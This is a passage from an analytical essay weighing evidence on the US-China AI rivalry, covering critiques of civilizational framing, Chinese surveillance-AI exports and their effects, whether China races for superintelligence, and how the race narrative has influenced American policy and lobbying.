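Kerry McInerney, a researcher on AI and ethics, objects to the contrast itself. Her term "Yellow Techno-Peril" refers to the "Yellow Peril", a racist idea from the late nineteenth century that portrayed East Asians as a collective threat to the West. *Kerry McInerney (Nee Mackereth)*, a profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes a book she is writing on how this idea and anti-Asian racism shape the geopolitics of AI. The worry is that a dispute between two governments could turn into one between civilizations, and people could fall under suspicion because of their ancestry.

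American officials have sometimes described the rivalry with China as one between civilizations. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, then the State Department's head of policy planning, called it a fight with a really different civilization. The commission was more careful in its language, attributing the threat to China's regime rather than to its people or culture.

The 2019 slides express doubt that either Chinese or American culture was "concretely more exceptional" at innovation, or that culture explained much about the competition. They also raise the possibility that anti-immigrant feeling could make the United States throw away its advantage in attracting talent.

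Cultural explanations do appear elsewhere in the debate. AI Now Institute quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee as saying that Chinese users tend to be more willing to trade privacy for convenience or security. AI Now replies that people in China have objected to face recognition in public places and housing complexes. If so, surveillance divides Chinese citizens from the authorities as well as China from the West. That counts against the idea of a clash of civilizations, but it fits the commission's focus on the regime.

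Careful language may not be enough to protect people, however. The commission wanted easier visas and green cards to attract more foreign researchers, and stricter vetting to prevent "problematic research collaborations". Klare argued in The Nation that officials could hardly do this vetting without systematically discriminating against Chinese scholars. He had some reason to worry. The Justice Department started its China Initiative against economic espionage in 2018 and ended it in 2022 after civil rights groups complained that it treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects.

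That program predates the commission's report, so the commission can't have caused it. But it shows why a distinction between the Chinese government and Chinese people is harder to apply than to state. Someone screening visa applications can see an applicant's nationality and university, but not what the applicant thinks of the Communist Party.

### Dividing the world into blocs

The Chinese government objects that Washington is dividing the world into camps. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. In it, China says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its social system, and opposes ideological lines and exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies,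 and proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI.

The commission's plan for an Emerging Technology Coalition does fit part of this description. The coalition was for "like-minded nations", and the commission listed among the dangers a threat to the cohesion of democratic allies "as an influential bloc of states". The reasoning was partly military. A footnote cites the concern that Chinese digital investments could eventually make some developing countries off-limits to American forces.

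The commissioners denied wanting a fragmented digital world and said they wanted other countries to have more choice. Paying for alternatives to Chinese networks would help provide that choice, but export controls take a choice away from the country they target. The objection about blocs is therefore stronger against the controls on chip-making equipment than against the digital democracy initiative.

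Beijing also has an interest in making this objection. It is the main target of the chip controls, and it blocks many foreign websites and platforms. Its insistence on respect for every social system would put one-party rule beyond criticism. As with the commissioners, these interests don't make the argument wrong.

The argument is more persuasive coming from countries that want to deal with both sides. Malaysia holds competitive elections and trades heavily with both the United States and China. According to the 2019 slides, its police were buying image recognition from Yitu, and its capital was testing a traffic system from Alibaba. Malaysia would lose something if it had to choose one supplier, even if it preferred American values.

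## Evidence on the points where the two sides disagree

### Whether Chinese exports spread repression

Other countries besides Malaysia deal with both sides. The broadest evidence comes from a survey the commission cited when it acknowledged that democracies also use AI surveillance. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found such systems in at least 75 of the 176 countries it examined. Chinese companies had supplied 63 countries and American companies 32, so roughly 20 or more must have had systems from both. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had supplied at least 50 countries, while the largest non-Chinese supplier, Japan's NEC, had supplied 14.

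These figures support the commission's view of China as a leading supplier, but they provide little information about how buyers used the technology. Feldstein recorded only whether a country had each type of system, so one city's cameras could count as much as a national network. He didn't separate lawful uses from abuses. His one full-time researcher and some volunteers relied on news stories, company documents and other public sources. He warned that Huawei might have an incentive to advertise its capabilities.

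Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, raised the count to 97 countries. It is hard to say how much of the growth is real. Greitens (2020) notes that Freedom House reported Chinese surveillance technology in 18 countries in 2018, and that an April 2019 report by an Australian think tank covered 43. Feldstein counted 63 that September. Freedom House had examined only 65 countries, so part of the increase must come from researchers looking at more countries.

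The commission's fear about exports depends on whether surveillance AI made its buyers more repressive or met a demand that already existed. The best evidence comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They started from Feldstein's bibliography, searched thousands of company and news pages, and identified 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China had the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. The economists then compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics, to avoid mistaking a generally close trading relationship for a special interest in surveillance.

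Relative to its other advanced exports, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such difference. This is good evidence for the commission's supporters, though China's deals were still split almost evenly between the two groups of countries.

The study's results on timing suggest that demand drove the imports. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance that it imported Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Beraja and colleagues found no such rise in mature democracies, or in imports of American surveillance AI. They also found no increase in imports before the unrest, so they interpret the unrest as a cause of the purchases. Because their data are annual, they can't tell whether a particular deal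 came before or after protests in the same year.

The economists also looked at elections in 46 autocracies and weak democracies from the mid-2000s to about 2020. Countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw larger declines in the quality of their elections. The economists suggest that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a government's move toward greater control, and they don't say that the imports caused the decline. When they ran the same test on imports from the United States, the estimated decline was about as large, though less certain. If the technology helps weaken elections, it may not matter much which country it comes from.

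The study's abstract goes further, suggesting that China "may be exporting its surveillance state". That is possible, but the average autocracy or weak democracy in the data had 8.5 import deals, of which only 2.2 were with China and 0.8 with the United States, so most were with other exporters. Germany was second only to China in "smart city" systems, which connect cameras and sensors across a city. An alliance of democracies that wanted to keep such tools from repressive governments would therefore have to restrain its own members' companies.

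Valentin Weber makes the opposing case in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, written for the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that Congress funds. He argues against two reasons for doubting that China's methods can spread, one of which is cost. Polyakova and Meserole, whose 2019 Brookings report the commission had cited as a warning, thought that most regimes could not afford China's full system and would find Russia's cheaper, mostly legal methods easier to copy. Weber replies that even Zimbabwe and Uganda have found the money, that Chinese sellers help with free trials, subsidies and state loans, and that Ecuador paid in oil.

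The other reason for doubt is that China's system depends on police and informers as well as machines, and few countries could copy the human part. Weber answers that other dictatorships have plenty of police and informers. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, while China a decade ago had one uniformed officer for about every 700. This is a good answer to the claim that the equipment would be useless abroad. But it also suggests that many buyers were already repressive, which makes it harder to blame China for their repression.

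Zambia is a better example of supply making a difference. Huawei engineers helped officials there get into opposition politicians' phones after the officials had failed on their own. The Chinese company gave a partly free country an ability it had lacked. Weber's report collects cases like this and does not test how common they are. Feldstein quotes Greitens as calling rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms abroad "thin to nonexistent". He also gives examples of systems that disappointed their buyers. Lahore, in Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and crime in the surrounding province stayed flat or rose over the next several years. (A system that fails to stop crime may still frighten protesters, of course.)

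On balance, the evidence supports the commission's claim that China sells these tools widely and is especially likely to sell them to less democratic governments. The evidence that the sales make those governments more repressive is much weaker.

### Whether political systems predict how governments use surveillance

The commission expected most governments to have AI surveillance and to differ mainly in what they used it for and what rules they set. Feldstein's data fit the expectation that most governments would have it. In 2019 he found such systems in 51 percent of advanced democracies, 37 percent of closed autocracies and 41 percent of the countries in between. By 2022, 52 of the 97 countries he counted with such systems were democracies of some kind.

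Feldstein concluded that a country's political system did not predict well whether it would adopt AI surveillance. Military spending was a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders used it. Wealth probably explains part of both patterns, because rich countries can afford both armies and surveillance systems, and most advanced democracies are rich.

Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies import relatively more surveillance AI than mature democracies do, but the difference was only about 3 percentage points after adjusting for wealth and for imports of other advanced technologies. Their data also exclude what democracies buy from their own companies. The two studies are therefore compatible, though they seem to disagree, and neither is evidence that democracies don't use these tools.

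The second half of the commission's claim, about purposes and rules, is harder to test. Feldstein wrote that whether officials use the technology for repression depends most on the quality of a country's governance. This is close to the commission's view, but his index can't confirm it.

His examples show that elections alone are not enough. Police in India have used face recognition in sweeps of poor neighborhoods where many Muslims live. In Baltimore, police secretly flew a plane that photographed the whole city every second for up to ten hours a day. A federal appeals court ruled a later version of the program unconstitutional in 2021. The commission had this kind of check in mind, but the ruling came years after the first flights.

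Critics can also cite more recent American programs. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement hired Palantir, an American data company, for about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system to help officials choose whom to deport and track their cases. The agency's officers also began using a phone app that identifies people by their faces. Courts and journalists can challenge these programs in ways that would be impossible in Xinjiang, but the United States still lacks the comprehensive federal privacy law that the commission's critics wanted in 2021.

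Three years before the Associated Press investigated American companies' role in China's surveillance system, Feldstein noted that American and European companies sold AI surveillance tools to China and that some of these tools reached an organization in Xinjiang. He found that well-funded governments usually avoid relying on one supplier. Saudi Arabia, for example, had safe-city systems from Huawei, cloud servers from Google and Microsoft, facial recognition cameras from NEC and mass surveillance equipment from Britain's BAE.

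Only three of the 23 American companies in the trade study, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had announced bans on such business. The bans differed in scope, and Microsoft's applied to police departments. Yet even before the first ban, in 2018, American exports went mainly to mature democracies. Beraja and colleagues think this may simply be because those countries are richer.

### Whether China is running the same race

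People who say that China is racing the United States in AI can mean two things. In 2021 the commission meant that Beijing wanted to lead the world in AI, a goal China stated openly in its 2017 plan. Since then, some Americans have made a stronger claim, that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and that whoever builds it first could dominate the world permanently.

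In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, first circulated in 2025, University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues against the stronger claim. He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He calls it plausible that the leader could at some point hold its advantage indefinitely (in a passage quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025), but he disputes that China is trying to win such a contest.

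China's published plans mostly support him. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. It is about spreading AI through industry, to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine, which are technologies that countries adopt over decades and no country wins. (The article's writer is a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's on a related paper, so this is not an independent second opinion.)

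Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones, since a government that wanted to surprise its rivals would be unlikely to announce it. Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't obviously racing "at any rate in public". Computing power is more informative because it is harder to hide. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a large state project to build general AI would require.

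Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build general AI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made it the company's primary objective. Interest in general AI is therefore not limited to Americans. But these Chinese companies have had much less money to spend than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

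The spending gap does not prove that China lacks the will to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. American export controls are one reason for the chip shortage, so supporters of the controls could argue that China looks uninterested in the race partly because the controls are working.

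Rendall and colleagues instead worry that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. There is a little evidence of this effect. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when Washington released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes the feedback that Suchman warned about in 2021.

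The evidence so far favors Ó hÉigeartaigh's view on superintelligence and the commission's view on China's wish to lead. It does little to weaken the commission's concern about values, because a China focused on spreading useful AI as widely as possible might sell more surveillance systems abroad than one that put its money into a single giant model.

### Whether the framing has changed American policy

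American officials and companies talk about AI as a contest with China, but it is much harder to show that this talk has changed what the government does.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. She grouped statements from 15 hours of testimony into themes, including "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies promote the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta, who ran a deepfake detection company, warned senators against "the Chinese model approach". Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that "strengthens open markets, open societies, and democracy", in contrast to what China was building.

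Leach argues that senators adopted this theme after industry witnesses had presented it, but her examples don't quite show that. Coons spoke at the first hearing, and Gupta didn't testify until the fifth. The industry witnesses Leach quotes from the first hearing talked about protecting innovation and did not mention China in those passages. Coons could have got the idea from many places, including the commission's report two years earlier. The study shows that the language was common in the Senate, but it can't establish where senators got it or whether it changed any law.

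The lobbying record is more direct, because lobbyists openly used China to argue against particular rules. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but in his veto message he objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them. The argument about China may have helped create opposition to the bill, but the veto alone can't show that it did.

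*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which supporters said the country needed in order to beat China. The House passed it in May 2025 as part of a larger bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Senate vote is evidence against the view, suggested by some critics, that invoking China is enough to win any argument in Washington.

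Companies have also cited competition with China when asking the government for money. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and the Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But the Pentagon might have asked for more money anyway, because AI improved a great deal in those years, which included the release of ChatGPT.

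Researchers could test whether a warning about China changes opinions by showing it to a random half of a group and then asking everyone about the same policy. The results would be weaker evidence about legislators, who also hear from lobbyists, donors and voters.

Chip policy is perhaps the best reason to doubt that the framing determines particular decisions. Biden restricted chip sales to China and Trump loosened the limits, while Anthropic has asked for tighter controls and Nvidia for looser ones. All of them say their policy keeps America ahead. The idea of a race may make officials feel they have to do something about China, but they have still disagreed about whether to sell it chips.
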